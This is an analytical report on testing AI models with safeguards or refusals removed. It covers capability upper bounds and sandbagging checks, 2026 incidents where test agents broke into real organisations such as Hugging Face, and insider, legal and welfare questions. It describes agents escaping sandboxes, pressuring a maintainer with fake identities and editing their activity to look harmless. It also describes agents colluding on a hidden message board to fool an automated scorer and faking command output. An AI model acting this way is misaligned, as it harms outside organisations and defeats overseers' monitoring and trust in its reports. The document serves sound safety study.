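Even a perfect estimate of a model's score only describes its performance on the proxy task, and the developer still has to connect that performance to the harm it cares about. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5 shows how weak that connection can be. On a virology test with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On an RNA sequence design task, Opus 5 had a higher median score and varied less across its eight attempts. It also matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting which modified virus shells would assemble properly.

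A difference appeared when Anthropic repeated the RNA task with a limit of 24 hours instead of two and gave each model eight graded reports from earlier attempts so it could improve on them. Opus 5 was slightly behind Mythos 5 on every measure but one.

The largest difference was on the 24-hour protein-design project, which Mythos 5 completed and an early snapshot of Opus 5 failed twice. Partway through one attempt, the snapshot stopped trying to distinguish the target protein from a nearly identical related protein. In the other, it produced no output for the last eight hours.

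Small differences in reliability could produce this pattern. Suppose a project has 40 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the project 67% of the time, while one that is right 95% of the time completes it only 13% of the time. The two would score nearly the same on a test of single steps. In real projects, a mistake is less likely to cause failure because a model can often notice and fix it, but a short test doesn't measure that skill.

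However, the project gives almost no upper bound on Opus 5's ability. Two failures in two attempts leave a 95% upper bound of 78% on its chance of success. The results are also weak evidence that Mythos 5 is better. If each model had a one-in-three chance of finishing, one success for Mythos 5 and two failures for Opus 5 would happen about 15% of the time. Anthropic had other reasons for its judgement, including Opus 5's general tendency to over-engineer its work, but it acknowledged that it had not run such experiments at scale.

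The automated tests could not settle the question because both models had done well on them. Anthropic describes its RNA and virus-shell tests as measuring skills that are necessary but not sufficient for designing dangerous biology. If a skill is necessary, a model that lacks it can't do the real task, so a low score puts an upper bound on what the model can do. A high score sets no such bound, so the developer needs a harder test or other evidence that the model would fail at a later stage.

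Developers also have to show that a skill is necessary, which is difficult when a model can take a different route from a human expert. For instance, a model that can't find errors in a laboratory procedure might still succeed by choosing a simpler procedure or asking someone in the laboratory for help.

### What an upper-bound claim has to state

A developer that wants to rely on a low score could claim, for example, "We are 95% confident that this model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at this task, so an attacker with 50 attempts has less than a 5% chance. This holds for six months if the weights stay secure." About 3,000 independent failures would support the 0.1% figure. Readers also need enough detail to judge whether the rest of the claim follows.

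A claim about the most a model can do should identify the model snapshot, the tools, the limits on time and computing, and any safeguards still active. It should give the number of separate tasks as well as the number of attempts, since 3,000 attempts spread over 10 tasks provide far less evidence than one attempt at each of 3,000 tasks. If the developer reports the highest of several scores, it should publish the others too.

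The developer also has to describe the attacker its claim covers. Limiting a test to 50 attempts may be reasonable if the attacker uses a monitored chat service, which could block the account, but it makes little sense if the attacker has downloaded the weights and can run the model all day. The developer should say how much skill, money and training data it assumes the attacker has, and why it believes its own testers had at least as much.

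Readers need to know whether the developer elicited the capability only by prompting a helpful-only model or also by training it on the task. If the developer only prompted the model, it has to give its evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging, including the share of deliberate sandbagging cases its monitor catches. If it trained the model, it should say how closely the training tasks matched the test, where the demonstrations came from, and how much of a known hidden skill the same procedure recovered.

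The developer then has to explain why a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one. This explanation usually relies on expert judgement, so the developer should name the step that the model can't do and consider whether the model, or a person helping it, could get around that step.

Finally, the claim needs a safety margin and an expiry date. It should also list the events that would make it expire sooner, such as a new scaffold, theft of the weights or a higher score from another team. A developer that can't supply these details still has a useful lower bound, but should choose its safeguards as if the model might have the capability.

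## Harm caused by tests run with safeguards off

Testers who measure a model's hacking skills turn off its filters and sometimes connect it to the internet. In 2026, models in such tests broke into the systems of real companies and tried to deceive real people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what happened in its tests.

### The incidents

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited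 its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did much more damage. OpenAI was testing Sol and an unreleased research model on the hacking test ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents escaped their isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on 41 production server instances, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a customer's account at a second company and a customer's application at a third, and broke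 into part of OpenAI's research systems.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI later rebuilt its compromised systems and told the maker of the vulnerable software about the flaws.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The count of agents covers only the main board up to 13 July, and some press reports mention thousands of agents on the board.

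OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations, in six runs dating back to April:

- Opus 4.7 reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. The package registry removed the package automatically.
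- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its account. Neither had noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic began helping them repair the damage.

All these runs used a test environment from Irregular, a contractor that also tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models, while running in that environment, attacked a real website and used credentials it had found to operate the site.

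### Which safeguards were off

| Test | Safeguards off | Had testers removed the model's refusals? | Isolation the testers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber filters | Not stated, probably not | Sealed off from AISI's other systems, with the internet open on purpose |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Cyber filters, the product's system prompt, and review of risky actions by a second model | No, according to Wijk and colleagues | No open internet access and no contact between agents |
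| Anthropic's runs at Irregular | Filters and the usual monitoring | No | No internet access |
| OpenAI's runs at Irregular | Some, which OpenAI does not list | Not stated | No internet access |

The published descriptions of the OpenAI models seem to conflict. In its first statement, OpenAI said they had "reduced cyber refusals", which sounds like a helpful-only version. Wijk and colleagues state that Sol was not helpful-only and that, as they understood it, neither was the research model. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI counted requests blocked by its filters as refusals. The research model may also have had less safety training than a product, since OpenAI says in its technical report that research runs often lack such training.

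AISI says it had not thought it needed to tell "models with alignment training" to avoid deceiving people, which suggests that it too was testing models with their usual training. None of these accounts attributes an incident to a helpful-only model, so they provide little evidence about how such a model would behave with the same access. It might behave worse, because many helpful-only models disregard instructions to refuse and could also disregard limits on a test.

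### What caused the conduct

Turning off the filters removed a barrier, but it doesn't explain why the agents went after targets outside the test. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. OpenAI's filters would probably have stopped much of the Hugging Face attack, but largely by blocking the test itself, since they would also have flagged the work ExploitGym had assigned.

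After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the system prompt and scaffold from OpenAI's coding product than with the plain prompts used for research models. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. They are some evidence that instructions matter, but OpenAI changed the prompt and the scaffold together, so the comparison doesn't show which one made the difference.

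When a test is this large, even a hundredfold drop in the share of agents that attack outside systems may not be enough to prevent harm. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems, a hundredfold drop would reduce the number of attackers from 1,000 to 10. Ten could still cause harm, since one agent started the main message board and one found the working Hugging Face credentials that it shared with the others.

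At Irregular, the faulty set-up was probably the main cause. The models had internet access, but the testers had told them they did not. In tests of both companies' models, a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real site. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models separately, so a shared flaw in the test environment is a better explanation than something peculiar to one company's training.

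Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This description fits some runs better than others. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and continued anyway. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The unreleased model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic sees this pattern as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents.

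AISI's results make the operational explanation less convincing for Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so a false statement that there was none can't easily explain why the model targeted real people. AISI is still uncertain when, or to what extent, the model understood that these people were real.

The rate of unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests also varied by model. They occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of the 35 with Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left online. Sol, for example, used a GitHub access token left by another company's agent. The other five models may also have stayed within bounds because they lacked the skill to exceed them.

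Impossible tasks seem to have led agents to look for other routes. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led agents to believe they couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But in other runs, agents had the instructions they needed and still misbehaved.

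ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved by the intended method, but only 22% have not been solved by any model. Models may have solved some of those tasks in other ways, which would explain the difference. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's version of the test did not check which method an agent had used.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret text that proved success on any task. They could have passed by submitting it, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. Most of what they did next was an effort to fool this scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that learning how the scorer worked was a stronger motive than finding answers in Hugging Face's datasets, which was the aim described in early reports, including one from Fortune (2026).

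Training had also encouraged this kind of behaviour. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment, and probing for such flaws became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI had also trained its models to work persistently and collaborate. In ExploitGym, agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board.

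It is less clear whether the models were pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic found no evidence of this in its runs, and OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as a by-product of trying to solve the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined it partly to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. That goes beyond trying to complete an assigned task, although the group's goal was still to get passing scores.

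The evidence best supports a combination of causes. Open or poorly secured network routes made the harm possible, while impossible tasks and habits learned in training led agents to use those routes. Missing refusal training has the least support as a cause. A firmer answer would require experiments that nobody has published. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models involved and, ideally, to test the effect of removing parts of the training data. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

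### How far test conditions differ from ordinary use

AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all stress that the public doesn't get models in these configurations. The hundredfold drop in OpenAI's experiment supports their point. OpenAI also found that its second-model review, which it offers in its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

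The conduct also occurred outside hacking tests. In May, an OpenAI agent in a training run couldn't open some files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to break through the network restrictions to reach them. Later that month, other agents in training used Hugging Face credentials that they had found online.

Some customers and developers also use models under conditions closer to those of the tests. Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to vetted partners with some of its safeguards lifted, and developers run their own models internally before the product safeguards are in place. AISI warns that capable agents in such settings may cause harm even if no one tries to misuse them. The claim about ordinary use is therefore strongest for the public products. Even for these, most of the evidence comes from the developers, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

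It is unclear how common the behaviour is, because the published rates measure different things. Anthropic found break-ins in about 1 in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 1 in 12. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, and its total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. AISI gave every run internet access and also counted less serious actions.

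### What testers changed

OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. OpenAI fixed some of the flaws and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the first alert, but that alert came three days after the behaviour began.

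All three organisations then tightened their tests:

- **Pauses.** Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym and stopped all training and use of the research model. A summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) says that Anthropic also halted training temporarily.
- **Isolation.** AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding finer network controls to its simulated networks. OpenAI is putting high-risk tests behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one failure doesn't open a way out.
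- **Live monitoring.** AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. OpenAI has extended automated monitoring of its models' reasoning to training and testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- **Outside contractors.** On 4 August, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and sets the conditions for stopping a test. Anthropic promised more rigorous checks on its contractors. Irregular paused the OpenAI tests and started work on a guide to safe testing.

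OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible for these agents, which wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating. The monitoring may not give such early warning if a model hides its intentions, as Astra did when researchers told it to.

Monitors also need accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained output that agents had faked to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Perhaps the logs accurately recorded the tools' output, which the agents had already falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments.

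Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Realism against containment

AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Without internet access, a model might fail a test only because it lacks one of those tools, and the testers would then underestimate it. Testers can also underestimate agents by testing them separately. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents on the message board achieved things together that none could have achieved alone.

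More access does not always make a test more accurate. An agent with internet access may find the answers online. Once ExploitGym agents shared a way to generate answers, their results no longer showed whether they could exploit the software. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's researchers had blocked websites with solutions to keep agents from looking up the answers.

Clearer instructions would help in some cases. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. But ExploitGym's instructions did specify the permitted method, and agents worked hard to get around that limit.

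Testers can also simulate the outside world. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI had tested a pre-release version of Astra this way with its cyber filters off. In 29.2% of runs, and without being asked, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against simulated targets outside the test's scope. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. That rate isn't directly comparable with Sol's 1 run in 35 on the live internet, because the simulation counted completed attacks and the earlier test counted any unsanctioned action. Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater skill at finishing an attack.

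A simulation is safe only if it is properly sealed, and a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently. In the July incidents, models instead treated real companies as part of an exercise. AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

Testers can reduce the risk by first running the test in a sealed environment, without internet access. If a model crosses a capability threshold in that test, testers already know it needs stronger safeguards, and internet access would add danger without changing that conclusion. They would then need to give internet access only to models that stayed below the threshold, which are likely to be less dangerous, and they could limit that access to approved sites and monitor the run live.

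## Ethical, legal and security limits on making such models

When a developer builds a helpful-only model to learn how dangerous its product could be, it creates a model more dangerous than the product. The developer then has to guard that model and decide who may use it and how much to publish about it.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

A thief who steals a helpful-only model can use it at once, without first removing any refusals. For a capable thief, that may save only a few days' work. People have stripped the refusals from large open-weight models within days of release, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article by the director of Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. The article also cites a successful attempt on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

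A maliciously fine-tuned model would save a thief much more work. OpenAI's version of gpt-oss, for example, required tools and data that few groups have. The risk of theft is a good reason to delete such a model after testing, although nobody could then rerun it to check a surprising result.

Insiders could also misuse such a model. A contractor who can only send requests to a model can't retrain it, so access to a version without refusals or filters gives them something they could not have made alone.

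Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists controls against weight theft among the protections for the company's stronger models. Anthropic also manually vets the users it exempts from its filters. The report includes a separate alignment assessment of a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests. Public commitments to delete such versions are hard to find, so outsiders can't tell how long developers keep them.

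The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure, in its August Risk Report, that its biology filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with basic technical training. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of anything they would have caught.

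Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written on the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that other such gaps are now more likely. It raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

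In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without its biology filters. Nobody took any model weights. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists another item from the August report, in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

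The Next Web's account concerns missing filters and doesn't mention helpful-only models, which would have been more dangerous in the same hands. The number of people with access makes a large difference. Suppose one person in 10,000 would misuse it. The chance that a group of n people includes at least one such person is

1 − 0.9999^n.

If one in 10,000 people would misuse a helpful-only model when given access, the chance that a group includes at least one such person is about 0.5% for 50 testers and over 99% for 50,000. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, but limiting access to a few dozen staff and logging everything they do would probably remove most of the insider risk without weakening the tests.

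### Tests that could produce hazardous knowledge

Testing a model for weapons skills may produce a correct answer that would help an attacker. Grading the answers can also be hazardous, because it shows which of several procedures would work.

Testers avoid much of this with proxy tasks. To give gpt-oss practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, Wallace and colleagues had o3 insert errors into procedures already on the internet, so nobody had to write a new dangerous one. In its virus-shell test, Anthropic uses adeno-associated viruses, which don't cause disease and often serve as carriers for gene therapy. Its RNA task gives the model scored sequences with almost no information about their origin or function.

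Other tests are closer to real misuse. In one, the model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and pass the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Opus 5 produced workable designs for 7 of 10 viruses with at least one screening method. Anthropic isn't confident that a higher score on this test means a model would be better at evading real checks. Still, a developer should guard the transcripts of such a test as carefully as it guards the model.

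Proxies leave more doubt than direct tests about whether a model can do the real task, but a developer can often accept that doubt and add safeguards anyway. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical-weapons red-teaming on Opus 5, relying instead on monitoring and on filters that block the most dangerous chemical content. This approach avoids producing hazardous chemistry but leaves no measurement for anyone else to check.

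Some subjects need a government tester because the model's answers have to be checked against classified facts. Most company staff, for example, aren't allowed to see the information needed to judge whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, they will use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also has testing agreements with the major developers that cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The drawback of classified tests is that the public can't examine the questions or the answers, even if it learns the result.

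The law also limits what testers may produce, keep and share. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government has declassified it. This could include a design written by a model, although the courts have never settled how far the rule applies to private work. Another federal law makes it a crime to share instructions for making bombs or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the person sharing them intends them to be used in a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans to use them in one. It should therefore not apply to ordinary safety testers.

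British law is broader, because section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist. This could include a saved transcript. A tester would have to rely on the defence of reasonable excuse, which covers academic research. Legislators wrote these laws before anyone tested AI models in this way, so testers need legal advice before they ask models about weapons.

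### Publishing the method and keeping the weights

OpenAI published its gpt-oss study but did not release the altered weights, and it described the malicious fine-tuning only in outline. Wallace and colleagues revealed little more than that they had rewarded the model for complying and trained it to use a web browser. They considered the objection that even this would help attackers, but judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk.

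That judgement seems right. Researchers had already shown many times that further training removes refusals, and people had published "uncensored" versions of many open models. The internal data, the exact settings and the finished weights would have saved an attacker real work, and OpenAI withheld those. But without them, readers can't repeat the attack to check whether OpenAI tried hard enough, even though the company relied partly on the results when it decided to release gpt-oss.

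Anthropic tried a compromise in an April 2026 risk report. It left passages that would make misuse easier out of the public version but showed them to some outside reviewers. Independent reviewers can then check the reasoning, though a company can still cut too much. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft against internal records. According to The Next Web, the model's review criticized the removal of an entire incident, which it described as among the most informative about alignment, when Anthropic could have given a less specific account. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair.

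### Stripped models already in circulation

Secrecy is harder to defend when anyone can download a model that doesn't refuse. In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published the second edition of a benchmark that measures how consistently models refuse to help terrorists, giving the most serious subjects more weight. The organisation tested 162 models and ranked 134, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*.

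Each model received 627 requests, apparently 209 questions asked in three ways, since ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* describes three rounds of just over 200 each. The user claimed to be a terrorist in one round and a safety researcher in another, and presented the requests as a clandestine operation in the third.

According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. Of the 134 models, 81 failed. The National reports that another 51 gave some useful advice. The remaining two, both Anthropic's, provisionally passed.

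All 13 models with their refusals removed failed. The original version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, while a version without refusals scored about 3. Most of the ordinary models were also easy to sway. A user who claimed to be a terrorist got a usable answer in slightly under 2% of cases, compared with 16.9% for one who claimed to be a safety researcher. Capability testers who introduce themselves as researchers may therefore see fewer refusals than they would with other wording.

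According to CBS News, the scores reflect how readily a model answers and do not show whether anyone could use the answers in practice. The fall from 97 to 3 therefore measures a change in willingness, not how accurate or useful the stripped model's answers were. A model with 8 billion parameters probably gets a lot of specialist chemistry and biology wrong.

The pilot edition's testers did try to measure usefulness, by comparing the answers of 27 models, two of them stripped of safety training, with what a competent person could find by searching the web. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions. This is some evidence against the common objection that everything a model might reveal is already online. However, Tech Against Terrorism did the grading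 itself, and these counts don't show how often each model gave such answers.

There is little evidence so far that terrorists use stripped models. According to CBS News, the October study found no use by terrorist or extremist groups apart from one extremist chatbot. A self-described Nazi built it from a stripped model and charged $14.88 for it. The finding seems to concern only stripped models, because Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which an AI tool gave practical help.

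These models are easy to find. In late September, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. ENTER.CO, citing WIRED, reports that stripped copies of new open models took an average of more than 24 days to appear in 2024 and now take less than three. In a release about the pilot, Tech Against Terrorism asked governments to treat the spread of such models as a major national-security concern. It now wants hosting sites to exclude stripped models from search results if they fail an independent test, and to require verified identity for access.

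Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, replied that the company moderates what it hosts. He welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many, but said some of its recommendations were incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. He also argued that a model stripped of its safety training isn't necessarily harmful, because refusals also block useful work. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its servers, advanced closed models misclassified the work as an attack and refused to help, so the company used Chinese open-weight models.

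His example shows that refusals can obstruct defenders. But it supports the use of open-weight models more clearly than the use of models with their safety training removed, because he did not say that anyone had removed it from the models Hugging Face used. A requirement to verify identity would also probably not have stopped a company in Hugging Face's position.

Public stripped models weaken the case for keeping some things secret. The idea of removing refusals is common knowledge, and hiding a stripped model that is no better than the free ones protects nobody. The case for secrecy remains strong for a helpful-only version of a leading closed model. According to the October study, some of the stripped models online are only months behind the frontier, so guarding the closed model delays attackers by roughly that long and gives defenders time to fix flaws in their software. Malicious fine-tuning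 also needs more protection than refusal removal, because stripped models online lack specialist training in the dangerous task.

### Access for outside evaluators

The clearest published cases of outside access involve models with their filters off. AISI and SecureBio both tested pre-release versions of Astra without filters, but SecureBio corrected its scores for refusals, which suggests that its version was not helpful-only. It is less clear which outsiders, if any, get helpful-only versions of the leading models.

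After the incidents in the summer of 2026, the terms for outside testing became stricter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company asked every outside organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. The faulty test environment at Irregular had shown that outside testing could be a weak point.

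Developers can reasonably object that each outside tester is another place where a dangerous model might leak. For most tests, they can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, giving the evaluator remote access and logging every exchange. This arrangement is harder to use for classified tests, because an agency can't put secret questions on a developer's ordinary machines. Either the developer moves the weights to a secure government site, or it builds its own secure site and staffs it with people who have clearance.

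When outsiders see only the served version of a model, their tests miss what it could do once modified. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in this way, with its safety training in place. It reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American systems. Its guardrails did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, so refusals probably had little effect on that score. But the institutes did not test a version with that training removed or with further training added, which attackers could make once Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Outsiders can now run that test, but Moonshot can no longer withhold the weights in response to the result.

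Outside reviewers can also find faults without a special version of a model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It found that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. A low capability score is harder to challenge from documents alone, because showing that the developer's prompts or tools were poor may require running the model with better ones.

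### People who read the output

People have to check harmful answers, because an automated grader may not correctly assess whether a laboratory procedure would work. Anthropic pays workers on outside platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which can mean provoking a model into harmful replies and reading them. It says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, and that they must follow its wellness standards for these workers. The standards are in its procurement contracts, so outsiders can't judge how much they protect workers.

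People who grade these models' answers read other harmful material besides technical answers about weapons. For example, anyone who graded the helpful-only GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues tested would have seen it recommend suicide to users who had asked innocent questions.

Automated grading can spare people most of this. In Anthropic's review of the 133 million unfiltered exchanges, staff read only 92 transcripts: the 62 that needed explaining and 30 chosen at random from the red-teaming transcripts. But the random sample included no transcripts that Sonnet 5 had left unflagged, so it could not reveal misuse that the model had missed. People still need to read some of the unflagged material, and employers can let them take breaks, refuse certain subjects and move to other work.

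Having fewer people read the model's outputs lowers the insider risk, but each person then reads more harmful text. Experts who grade answers about weapons also learn which ones are correct.

### Whether the training wrongs the model

The argument that helpful-only training could wrong a model assumes the model may have interests that matter morally. Its earlier training gave it something like values, which lead it to refuse to help with a poisoning. Further training then makes it help. If those values are really its own, the developer has made it act against them, somewhat like drugging a person into doing something they find abhorrent. This would wrong the model even if it felt no distress.

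Some of what models write fits this argument. Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often disavowed their harmful answers when questioned. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 gives a higher probability of being a moral patient (a being whose interests count) than earlier Claude models did. Opus 5 also puts more priority on channels for input, such as having its notes on training considered. Anthropic nonetheless assesses the model's welfare as broadly similar to that of earlier models.

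A sceptic could answer that a model trained on human writing would produce expressions of regret whether or not it felt anything. Opus 5's responses often include the caveat that it can't introspect reliably. Training also produced the refusals, so it is unclear why the developer should have an obligation to respect the values the model had before the refusals were removed but not the ones it had afterwards.

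The argument applies better to retraining a finished model than to using a branch that never had harmlessness training. Such a branch has fewer of these values to override, although it may have absorbed some from its pre-training text. Training a coherent helpful-only character doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Models trained on documents about such a character rarely expressed regret and tended to deny having feelings, but a model trained not to object could still have something to object to.

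*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* looked for signs of emotion in the models' activations. The researchers had Qwen3-30B-A3B write short stories that each expressed an emotional state, and used the stories to train a probe for each state. They then gave their helpful-only versions of the model pairs of questions. One question in each pair was harmless, such as which houseplants are poisonous. The other was the same question with an added sentence revealing that the user wanted to harm someone. The researchers measured how closely the activations during each answer matched each probe.

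On harmful requests, the probes for guilt and desperation responded more strongly and those for calm and happiness less strongly, though calm still generally registered above the negative emotions. The researchers concluded that the training was probably not hiding strong negative emotions behind calm answers. The models with a trained character had lower readings for guilt and desperation than the one with compliance training alone, but the difference between their readings on harmless and harmful requests was not meaningfully smaller.

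This is only weak reassurance. The conclusion relies partly on comparing the raw readings for calm and guilt. Raw readings vary greatly from layer to layer, so the researchers consider them less meaningful than differences between models. An answer about poisoning might activate the guilt probe because of its subject, as a story about a poisoner could. More fundamentally, the probes detect how a model represents emotions, and a model could represent guilt without feeling it. The experiment also covered only versions of one fairly small model.

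The welfare argument gives developers a reason to take easy precautions, such as starting from a branch without harmlessness training and running no more harmful conversations than the test requires. The argument seems too uncertain to justify ruling out a test that could prevent many deaths.

### When the information is worth the danger

A more dangerous model is worth building only if the test result could change what the developer does. Let q be the probability that it changes a decision, and B the loss that the better decision would avoid. Let t be the probability that someone steals or misuses the model, or that it causes harm during the test, and D the damage it would add to what could have happened without it. If K stands for the other costs, including those to testers and possibly to the model, the test is justified when

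q × B > t × D + K.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that q is 5%, t is 0.1%, and B and D are equal. The expected benefit is then 50 times the expected damage, so it could still outweigh large additional downsides. But t may be hard to estimate. For example, before July 2026, few people would have considered an attack on Hugging Face a likely result of a hacking test.

D depends on what attackers could do anyway. It is small for a helpful-only version of a model whose weights will soon be public, because attackers could make their own within days. It is larger for a leading closed model, and larger still for a version trained on the dangerous task.

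Testers can limit the danger by starting with the least modified version of the model that might settle the question. If the model crosses the threshold with only its filters off, removing its refusals as well may add little. If it scores low and refusals could be the reason, a helpful-only version is usually worth making. Malicious fine-tuning is easiest to justify before an open-weight release. For a closed model, it makes sense mainly when customers can fine-tune the model or when theft by a well-funded attacker is a serious concern.

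The developer should decide before the test which results would lead it to delay the release, add safeguards or keep the weights private. If no result would change its plans, it should not build the version without safety training.
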